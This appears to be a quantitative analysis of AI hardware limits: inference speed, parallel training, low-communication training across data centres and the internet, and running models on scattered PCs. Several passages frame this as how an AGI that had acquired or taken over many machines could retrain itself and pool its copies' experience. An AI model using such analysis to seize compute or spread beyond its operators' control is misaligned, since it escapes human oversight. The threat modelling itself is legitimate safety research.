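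The ring is a simplification, since engineers use tree-shaped networks for larger groups, and in these the delay grows more slowly as chips are added. But real exchanges also have fixed delays. Erdil's more detailed model takes its delays from NVIDIA's communication software, which needs 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange and another 10 each time the number of eight-chip servers taking part doubles. Launching each calculation adds 4 microseconds, and the memory sustains only three quarters of its rated bandwidth. With these figures, the running example reaches a top speed of about 85 tokens per second on 32 chips, half of what the simple formula gives. Adding too many chips still slows it down, and it runs slightly slower on 64 chips than on 32.

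Long texts slow the model further, because the chips must reread what they have stored about the earlier text for every new token. At 2.5 MB per token, 80,000 tokens take up as much memory as the parameters, and the example model's top speed falls from 180 to about 140 tokens per second. Newer designs store much less. The simple formula can also underestimate speed, because it assumes that the chips do nothing useful while they exchange results. Forty H100s could hold one layer of the example model in their on-chip caches, so they could fetch the next layer during the wait and reach about 230 tokens per second.

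In 2024, the fastest commercial services on NVIDIA chips ran Meta's Llama 3 models at about 400 tokens per second for the version with 8 billion parameters and 150 for the one with 70 billion. Both speeds were within a factor of about two of the maximum predicted by the simple formula.

### How far hardware could go

In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA Research estimated how fast hardware could run language models if the software wasted no time. Their model, LIMINAL, adds the delay of the exchanges to the time for reading or arithmetic, whichever is longer, as Erdil does. But they assume only three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16 chips and 0.2 microseconds in a smaller one. Erdil's ring takes 8.6 microseconds with 28 chips.

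With memory like that of the Blackwell generation, 128 chips could run the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 776 tokens per second for a single user. No system with such memory reached 1,000 on a model that large with long texts. Faster kinds of memory, some still in development, raised speeds to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second with texts of 128,000 tokens. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can "easily reach" 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. Exchanges between chips must also take only about a microsecond, or waiting for them will use up the time saved by faster memory.

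In the running example of 128 H100s, LIMINAL's assumptions give 0.47 milliseconds of reading and 0.45 milliseconds of exchanges per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second. Erdil's ring gives 115 tokens per second on the same chips, almost entirely because each exchange takes longer.

For an AGI's first cluster, the LIMINAL figure is best treated as an upper limit, because Davies and colleagues took their delays from other kinds of fast hardware, and an AGI could rewrite its cluster's communication software but not replace the links and switches. Still, better software can evidently increase speed a lot. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI serves GPT-6 Astra on ordinary Blackwell chips at up to eight times its standard speed, after using its own models to improve the chips' software. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the standard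 speed as 47 tokens per second, so the fast version would reach up to about 380. Some of the gain probably comes from serving fewer users at once, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close this speed is to the limit without knowing the model's size.

### Keeping the model on the chip

Some companies avoid slow reads from off-chip memory by keeping all the parameters on the chip. Cerebras makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut dozens of chips. Each wafer holds 44 GB, according to the company's own *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). A large model occupies several wafers, and each token passes from one to the next. The example model would need five wafers.

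OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol runs on this hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Smaller models run faster. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports Cerebras's claim of 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for a dense Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It also lists 3,431 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on chips from Groq, another maker of such hardware. By the square-root rule, the Cerebras machine would run the example model at roughly 1,200 to 1,500 tokens per second, and a model would have to be as small as about 4 billion parameters to reach 10,000. These estimates are rough because the rule comes from ordinary AI chips.

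Even a huge increase in memory bandwidth makes a copy only modestly faster. Erdil noted that Groq's earlier chips had up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth against the H100's 3.3, yet generated text only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA service. This fits the formula, since the cube root of the 24-fold difference in bandwidth is 2.9. A developer whose cluster consists of ordinary chips cannot convert them into high-bandwidth ones, so its AGI would have to rent time on those, which are much scarcer.

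### Reading fewer parameters, or writing more tokens per pass

A single copy runs faster on a sparse model because the chips read only the parameters that the current token uses. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its top speed on six H100s would be about 460 tokens per second. Much of this advantage disappears when copies share the chips, because each copy needs a different part of the model. If ten copies each use a random tenth of the parameters, the chips must read 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, of the model. With fifty copies, the chips must read nearly all of it.

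LIMINAL probably underestimates the speed of sparse models. It puts DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, at 52 tokens per second for one user on eight chips, about the speed expected if the chips read every parameter for every token. Erdil assumes that with a single user the chips read only the parameters active for each token, and finds a top speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 122 for the dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

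Other methods get several tokens out of one pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together, as it would when reading a document. It accepts the predictions up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues from there. The acceptance rule ensures that every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

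If the small model proposes g tokens and the large one accepts each with probability a, a pass yields (1 − a^g)/(1 − a) tokens on average, according to Erdil's formula. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 per cent. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 966 tokens per second guesses five tokens at a time for the example model, with an acceptance rate of 80 per cent. Each pass then yields an average of 3.4 tokens, and the example model's speed rises from 180 to about 310 tokens per second. Even with unlimited instant guesses, a pass could yield no more than five tokens on average at that acceptance rate. The gain is also likely to be smallest where the reasoning is hardest, because a small model will guess badly there.

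The method in *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding Using Jacobi Forcing* (Hu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) works without the small model. It fills a block of text with random tokens and has the model revise all of them at once, repeatedly, until nothing changes. The result is the text the model would have produced one token at a time by always picking the most likely token. A model not trained for this gains little, because it rarely gets more than one further token right per pass. Hu and colleagues trained models on the models' own sequences of revisions, and the trained models wrote code nearly four times as fast with a small loss of quality.

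Diffusion language models are designed to fill in many positions at once. Wei and colleagues tested one that computes 32 tokens per pass and keeps 3.8 of them on average. It produced up to 3.2 times as much text as an ordinary model on a lightly loaded chip, but the ordinary model produced up to 6.2 times as much on a busy chip because it discards none of the tokens it computes.

These methods all use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, and they all gain mostly from predictable text, so an operator who combined them could not expect the gains to multiply. The measurements support a speedup of two to four times.

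### The price in copies

According to the simple formula, the 28 chips that run one copy of the example model at 180 tokens per second could run 300 copies at that speed, producing about 40 per cent of their maximum output. Erdil calls this unrealistic, because every copy's intermediate results have to cross the links between chips. In one of his examples, running 100 copies of a model of similar width adds 16 microseconds to each exchange between chips. The example model needs 400 exchanges per token, so the delay would total 6.4 milliseconds, more than the entire time per token without it. Very fast service therefore requires small batches, which leave some of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

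The waste is greatest at the top of the speed range. In Erdil's best-value arrangement for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, eight H100s serve 58 copies at 61 tokens per second each. The fastest arrangement uses 48 H100s to run a single copy at 122 tokens per second, so doubling the speed cuts the output per chip by a factor of about 170. Davies and colleagues also find a steep tradeoff. For a 70-billion-parameter model, giving up the last 10 per cent of speed increases the output per watt nearly 30-fold. With the 405-billion-parameter model, 128 of their chips could serve one user at 776 tokens per second, or about 12,000 users at 28 tokens per second each.

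The example cluster would run about 3,600 copies at 180 tokens per second if each group of 28 chips served a single copy, but it could run far more at moderate speeds. Erdil's best-value arrangements produce about 2,100 tokens per second per chip for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with each copy running at 107 tokens per second, and about 440 per chip for the larger model. The cluster's output of 10⁸ tokens per second is 1,000 per chip, which falls between those two figures, so it could plausibly run about a million copies at 80 to 100 tokens per second. That is eight to ten times the speed used for human-equivalents in the copy counts.

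Commercial prices also suggest that moderate extra speed is cheap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* listing gives a standard price of $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for $40.

An AGI working without people would not need some of the response speed that AI services provide today. These services promise users a quick first word and then text at reading pace, usually 10 to 20 tokens per second. In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the strictest guarantee of a quick first word reduced operators' output by 15 per cent for texts of 8,000 tokens and 60 per cent for texts of 64,000. AGI copies that worked mainly with one another could drop such guarantees and recover that output.

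### Compared with human thought

Amodei predicts that a powerful AI will work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a person works at ten tokens per second, that is 100 to 1,000 tokens per second.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard speed | 47 | 5 |
| Example model on H100s, detailed model | 85 | 8 |
| Example model on H100s, simple formula | 180 | 18 |
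| Example model on Rubin chips, simple formula | 370 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast on Blackwell chips | about 380 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras chips | 750 | 75 |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama on Cerebras chips | 2,100 to 2,500 | 210 to 250 |

The prediction looks reasonable when speed is measured in tokens. Ordinary chips can reach the lower part of the range, and chips with on-board memory can reach the upper part. At 18 times human speed, a copy would do a year's worth of thinking in about three weeks.

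But the amount of thought per token varies. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work. At that rate, a single copy writing 750 tokens per second would do an hour of human work in 2 to 22 minutes, or 3 to 27 times as fast as the person. At 180 tokens per second, it would need 9 to 93 minutes and could be slower than the person. Better models may need fewer tokens or fewer steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that in simulations of long computer-use tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often.

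Copies also spend time waiting for other programs. When Er's company tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, the fast version completed the work 5.6 times as fast, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12 per cent of the original time went to something other than writing, such as running code. Even infinitely fast writing would have made the work less than nine times as fast. Work that involves long computations or laboratory experiments would gain less. For whole jobs, the evidence therefore supports the bottom of Amodei's range much better than the top, though pure reasoning, such as mathematics, could come closer to the top.

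A thousand times human speed would mean 10,000 tokens per second, the speed at which Davies and colleagues think better hardware stops being enough. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared processor and neuron speeds and suggested a possible advantage of 20 million-fold. At 180 tokens per second, the example model computes 18,000 layers per second. If one layer corresponds very loosely to one round of neurons firing, the advantage is only 180-fold. The processors are as fast as he said, but for each layer they must fetch 2 GB of parameters and exchange results four times.

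## Training one model across many machines

Running a finished model leaves its parameters unchanged. An AGI would have to train a model to create a larger successor or to have all its copies learn from what each had experienced. Training moves far more data between machines than running a model does.

A copy that answers questions over a network sends and receives only text, at a few bytes per token. In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Machines that train one model together must combine their gradients before the next step, or their versions of the model will diverge. In the running example, a gradient with two bytes per parameter takes up 400 GB, about as much data as all the text the whole cluster could write in a quarter of an hour.

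*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference to enforce a ban on large training runs. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group a very slow outside link, which could carry text to users but not gradients to other groups.

### Four ways to divide the work

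In data parallelism, each group of chips holds the whole model and processes its own part of the batch, then the groups add up their gradients. In tensor parallelism, the chips split every layer between them and combine partial results within each layer. This method also lets a single copy of the model generate text faster. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers, passing each token's values forward and gradients back. Expert parallelism applies to sparse models, whose layers contain alternative blocks called experts. Each chip holds some of the experts, and each token's values travel to the chip holding the expert that will process them.

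*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for how much data each method sends. The table applies them to the running example, with a batch of 4 million tokens, two bytes per value and the work split into two parts. N is the number of parameters, b the tokens per batch, L the number of layers, d the width and k the number of parts. The last row assumes a sparse model of the same width and depth.

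| Method | What the chips send | Values per step | Data per step, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A gradient for every parameter | 2N(k − 1) | 0.8 TB |
| Tensor | Partial results in every layer | 4Lbd(k − 1) | 39 TB |
| Pipeline | Each token's values, at each boundary between chips | 2bd(k − 1) | 0.2 TB |
| Expert | Each token's values, between layers | 2bd(L − 1)(k − 1)/k | 10 TB |

Large training runs combine these methods. Tensor parallelism sends so much data that it works best among chips in the same server. Data parallelism works better over long distances because the amount of data it sends does not grow with the batch size, so a larger batch allows more arithmetic per exchange.

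Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but it can leave chips idle. With P stages and a batch cut into m pieces that go through the pipeline one after another, each chip is idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. With ten stages, chips are idle 90 per cent of the time if the batch is a single piece and 18 per cent if it is cut into 40. A newer schedule removes this idle time if there are at least 2P − 1 pieces. But the chips must read their parameters from memory again for each piece, so cutting the batch into smaller pieces means more memory reads.

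### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that training must pass each token's values through the layers one after another and start each step from the parameters that the previous step produced. Chips can therefore divide up only the width of the layers, the experts and the tokens in a batch. If the number of chips grows faster than these do, each chip gets a smaller piece of work. An H100 needs to multiply matrices of about 900 by 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy while it reads from memory. Each multiplication also takes a minimum time, however small the matrices are, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured at about 4.5 microseconds on the older A100.

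Larger batches would give each chip more to do and reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and a larger batch averages out the noise. In a standard approximation, the progress made in one step is

progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + c/b)

where c is the critical batch size. A batch of that size achieves half of the maximum. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 per cent, so it takes ten times the computing for 1.8 times the progress.

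The shortest possible training time follows from these two sequences. Suppose one multiplication and the communication that goes with it take at least t seconds. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two rounds on the way back, so a step takes at least 4Lt. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model needs 20N/b steps, which gives

minimum training time = 80NLt/b

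Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds for t, 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens. With these values, the largest model that could finish training in three months would have about 440 trillion parameters and take about 2×10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips would not raise this limit, which they call the latency wall.

Efficiency starts to fall much earlier, because the network between servers cannot carry data quickly enough. In simulations of three-month runs on H100s, utilization drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2×10²⁸ FLOP for dense models or 7×10²⁸ for sparse ones. Beyond that point, a bigger cluster still trains faster, but its chips are idle more of the time.

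Both limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that they could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. Their model also leaves out chip failures, which makes it somewhat optimistic.

Better hardware would raise the limits. If all the chips were linked as fast as those within one server, efficiency for dense models wouldn't drop until 4×10²⁹ FLOP. Cutting every delay tenfold would move the drop to 10²⁹ FLOP, and doing both would move it to 5×10³¹ FLOP. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how far developers can take this without making the models worse.

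The critical batch size may matter most. The baseline assumes that it grows with about the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek found growth closer to the cube root, which would move the drop in efficiency to 3×10³³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. If a dense model with 100 layers could use such batches equally well, both limits would rise about 250-fold. The latency wall may therefore not be a lasting barrier.

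The rule of 20 tokens per parameter may also change. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron et al., 2026) recommends training much larger models repeatedly on the same text. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, its formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the usual rule, divided among an ensemble of models whose predictions are combined. This would make it easier to use more chips, because larger models do more arithmetic in each step and ensemble members that train separately do not have to exchange gradients with each other. However, the recommendation extrapolates far beyond the paper's experiments.

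### How close the runs of 2026 are

The largest developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, but the capacity of their data centres limits how large those runs can be. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so 70 runs come to about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to have more than twice Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026. That would allow a three-month run of a little over 3×10²⁷ FLOP, about a sixth of the level at which efficiency starts to fall. By the end of 2027, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do about 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP in three months, still below that level.

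Open projects are much further from the limits. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that began in August 2026 and was due to take about three months. The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and trains on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of what the example cluster could do in 100 days.

The example cluster performs 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, well below the limits for a three-month run. It would take about 33 hours to train the example model on 4 trillion tokens, while the formula gives a minimum of one hour.

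But the limits fall with the square of the training time, so they matter more if an AGI wants to train a model quickly. For a one-day run they are about 8,000 times lower, and on the baseline assumptions efficiency starts to fall at 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP. The example cluster does slightly more than that in a day, 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents would do about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, and much of its capacity would be wasted, though it could still run efficiently with batches of 63 million tokens. How quickly an AGI could retrain itself from scratch on a very large cluster therefore depends heavily on the critical batch size.

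### Connecting distant data centres

When machines at n sites combine gradients by passing them around a ring, Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the time as

T = 2(n − 1)/n × M/B + 2(n − 1)α

Here M is the size of the gradient, B is the bandwidth of each link and α is the delay per message. Exchanging the running example's 400 GB gradient between two sites takes about nine hours at 100 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a good home connection. Training on 4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes a million steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 1,000 years.

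Large developers avoid this problem with dedicated optical fibre. The full example cluster needs about 0.12 seconds of arithmetic per step. If its owner split it between two sites, a 27 Tbit/s link could exchange the gradients in that time. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 Tbit/s.

Epoch AI worked out a much larger case, in which 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre, together draw 10 GW. Over 100 days, they use 5×10²⁸ FLOP to train a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step takes 4.8 seconds of computing. Signals take only 24 milliseconds to travel the network, and with links of 6,000 Tbit/s, the whole exchange of data between sites takes about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips were idle during these exchanges, training would take less than 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million,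 under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

The plan depends on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size that Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step would take only 0.27 seconds of computing, so waiting 0.22 seconds for each exchange would nearly double the training time. Smaller batches would make the plan more expensive but would not rule it out, because developers could buy faster links or overlap the exchanges with computing.

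Developers already do this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several leading models were trained across more than one data centre. An AGI could use its owner's sites as a single training cluster if they were already linked in this way, but it could not lay thousands of kilometres of new fibre in a few days to link them.

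### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), short for "distributed low-communication", makes slower links usable. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H ordinary steps and ends up with its own parameters, θₘ.
3. Each site sends the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update θ. The update includes momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.
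5. All sites start again from the new θ.

The sites communicate once every H steps instead of every step. DiLoCo used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality. In the running example, setting H to 500 would reduce the average traffic from 400 GB to 0.8 GB per step. But the sites would still have to send all 400 GB at once, and their chips would wait until it arrived.

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and sends different fragments at different times while training continues. It also sends each value as a four-bit number. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Streaming DiLoCo needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

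SparseLoCo compresses the updates further by having each site send only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the update is 146 times smaller than one with 32 bits for every parameter. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep going in the same direction are eventually sent. A compressed update for the example model would be about 5.5 GB.

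All of these methods make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines the fragments that have arrived. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens, and a site that fails can catch up later.

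*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that some chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. When split into eight independent groups, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time. The figure was 58 per cent for a conventional system that carried on without the failed chips, and 27 per cent for one that could not carry on with fewer chips.

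The method can also use machines that become available partway through a run, which an AGI acquiring computers would need. In one test on a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues quadrupled the number of groups for part of the run. Training took 62 per cent of the original time, compared with a best possible 50 per cent. Conventional training with the same extra machines took 80 per cent.

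### What is lost in quality

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging their parameters doesn't give the same result as training one model on all the data. Epoch AI cites a finding that going from one site to eight hurts performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times the computing of a single cluster to get the same result. An AGI that had taken over many machines could still train this way, but it would lose most of the advantage of having them.

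The loss seems smaller in more recent work. Douillard and colleagues compared training across eight groups with ordinary training on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and found that the two methods performed about the same at every size. In Douillard's announcement, the average test scores are 64.1 per cent for the new method and 64.4 per cent for ordinary training. These models are small, and eight groups are far fewer than 10,000, so the results are weak evidence of how well a frontier model would train across thousands of sites.

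### The largest runs over the internet

Lidin and colleagues compared three models trained over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Time spent computing | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 82% | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | not given | 24.2% |
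| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 94.5% | 67.1% |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with eight-bit updates on up to 112 H100s. Its sites computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8 minutes exchanging updates. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, and anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join the training. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 in any round. A program tested whether the updates improved the model and rejected bad ones.

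Covenant-72B's participants computed for 20 minutes and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 110 Mbit/s for sending and 500 Mbit/s for receiving. At 110 Mbit/s, sending a compressed update of about 2 GB would take 143 seconds, roughly twice the reported exchange time, so the real connections were probably faster.

Covenant-72B is close in quality to an ordinary model from 2023. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent on MMLU, slightly below Covenant-72B, but did better on most of the other tests. The models also trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the slow links.

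Douillard reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over faster links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centres can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

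Covenant-72B's training took about 5×10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025. Epoch AI found that the compute used for training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteer projects can gather enough chips this decade. An AGI might gather them by other means, so the technical obstacles matter more to the question of its initial hardware.

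Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be a manageable obstacle, but the critical batch size makes it harder to overcome as the number of chips grows. Covenant-72B's training steps took about 40 seconds each because so few chips were working on them. If 100,000 H100s scattered over the internet trained the example model in batches of 4 million tokens, a step would take 0.12 seconds. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps. At that interval, each site would have less than 4 seconds to send its 5.5 GB update, which would require about 12 Gbit/s. With 500 steps between exchanges and batches of 63 million tokens, 46 Mbit/s would be enough for sending, though receiving the other sites' updates could require more bandwidth. Epoch AI notes that developers have not yet tested many of these techniques together or at large scale.

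Each site in a DiLoCo run must also hold the whole model. The company Pluralis Research avoids this requirement by giving different layers to different machines and compressing the values that pass between them up to 100-fold. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The approach becomes more practical for larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic.

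### Copies that share what they learn

Scattered copies could learn together without exchanging gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Remote copies can make the attempts and send them as text to a central cluster, which does the training and sends back new parameters. Epoch AI reports that the copies can often be two to five updates out of date without causing problems. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts from more than 800 machines. Together, these machines used four times as much computing as the ones that did the training.

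In the running example, an attempt of a million tokens takes up about 4 MB, which a copy could send in a third of a second at 100 Mbit/s. The new parameters take up 200 GB at one byte each, so a copy would need over four hours to download them at that speed, or less than three minutes at 10 Gbit/s. An AGI that had spread to many computers could therefore pool its experience every few hours over ordinary connections, as long as it still had one large cluster to train on.

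## Running a system on scattered computers over the internet

Copies scattered over the internet can pool what they learn only if the machines can run them in the first place. A forum estimate from the early 2010s assumed that they could. It started from Folding@home, a volunteer project in which about 290,000 home computers and game consoles together performed around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It supposed that PCs would become a hundred times as powerful over twenty years, that an AGI would have the use of 350,000 of them, and that one copy would need 10¹³ FLOP/s:

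(10¹⁵ ÷ 290,000) × 100 × 350,000 ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,000

The AGI could therefore increase its computing capacity 12,000-fold, or run 12,000 copies of itself. A sceptic in a related discussion answered that splitting a computation among many machines is not trivial. A later commenter, who worked on software for AI chips, argued that linked home computers could not run a neural network at a useful speed because it has to move too much data.

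Even when the copies run separately, the estimate depends on splitting each one across multiple PCs. It assumes each PC supplies 3.4×10¹¹ FLOP/s, so a single copy would need about 29 PCs working together as one machine.

The estimate also assumes that the AGI starts with only enough hardware to run one copy. Suppose instead that it starts on the running example's cluster, and that each of the 350,000 PCs has an RTX 4090 graphics card, with 24 GB of memory and about 1 TB/s of bandwidth. Together the PCs have 8.4 million GB of memory and about 350,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, almost the same as the cluster. Adding them would at best double the AGI's hardware, so a gain of thousands of times is possible only if the AGI starts with very little hardware.

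### One copy split over many machines

The example model's parameters fill 200 GB, so it needs about ten 24 GB cards, with some room for text. The simplest division is by layers, as in pipeline parallelism, with ten of the 100 layers on each card. Each card passes 12,288 numbers per token to the next, or about 25 KB at two bytes each, and the last card returns the finished token to the first.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, give the time for each hop as

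time per hop = delay + (tokens in the batch × bytes per token) ÷ bandwidth

With a delay of 50 ms and a connection of 100 Mbit/s, one token takes 52 ms per hop (50 ms of delay plus 2 ms to send the data), or 0.52 seconds for all ten hops. Each card also needs 20 ms to read its share of the parameters, which adds 0.2 seconds. The copy therefore writes about 1.4 tokens per second, a seventh of the human speed of ten tokens per second. On 28 H100s in one cluster, the same model reaches 180 tokens per second.

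Faster connections would save at most 2 ms per hop. Even without any delay, the copy would write only 5 tokens per second, because the cards read their shares one after another.

If the operator split every layer among the cards, they could read at the same time but would have to exchange results 400 times per token. At 50 ms per exchange, a token takes 20 seconds. If the machines pass their results around a ring, as in the cluster calculation, it takes six minutes. One forum critic guessed that waiting for data could slow a network of gaming cards by a factor of 1,000 or more. That is about right for this method, which is at least 3,600 times slower than the 28 H100s. Splitting the model by layers is about 130 times slower than the H100s.

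The ten cards can produce many more tokens per second in total than a single copy does. Each card works for only 20 ms of the 720 ms that a token takes, so about 36 copies could take turns on the same cards and together produce 50 tokens per second, though each copy would still produce only 1.4. Batching several copies' tokens at each turn would raise the total further, up to the 500 tokens per second that a 100 Mbit/s link can carry.

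Memory runs out sooner. With the parameters loaded, the ten cards have 40 GB free, enough for 16,000 tokens of text in a standard design, or 160,000 in one that stores a tenth as much data per token. If 36 copies share the 160,000 tokens, each gets about 4,400, or some 3,300 words.

*DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. A delay of about 60 ms between the US east and west coasts had cut the output of a widely used serving program by 58 per cent. The DeServe system moves the stored text of waiting copies into the PC's ordinary memory and adjusts the number of batches in transit so that the cards stay busy. On slow networks it produced 6.7 to 12.6 times as much text as existing software, but it does not speed up a single chain of thought.

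Speculative decoding does speed it up, because the large model can check several guessed tokens in one trip around the network. According to *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025), checking k tokens at once on N machines with a delay of t₁ per link saves roughly

(N − 1) × t₁ × (k − 1)/k

for each token. With ten machines, 50 ms and five tokens, that is 0.36 seconds out of 0.45. The formula assumes that the model accepts every guess. At an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, five guesses yield 3.4 tokens per trip, and the example copy would write about 4 tokens per second.

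The gain shrinks when many copies share the network, because rejected guesses also use bandwidth on every link. Chen and colleagues' system calculates the bandwidth below which guessing no longer gives a net gain, and switches it off below that point.

### Measured speeds

The best-known early system of this kind was Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), which let volunteers each host a few layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, close to the size of the example model. Petals produced 0.83 tokens per second on 14 servers in Europe and North America, compared with about 4 tokens per second on eight data-centre chips in one place.

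Borzunov and colleagues also varied the network conditions in a test with 12 simulated servers. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s did not change how fast the system generated a short text, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms reduced the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. When eight users shared the slow network, each lost only about 20 per cent of their speed, so total output rose more than sixfold.

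Splitting a model across computers is still faster than running it all on one small machine. A PC with enough ordinary memory can hold all of BLOOM and feed it to the graphics card layer by layer, but each token then takes at least 5.5 seconds.

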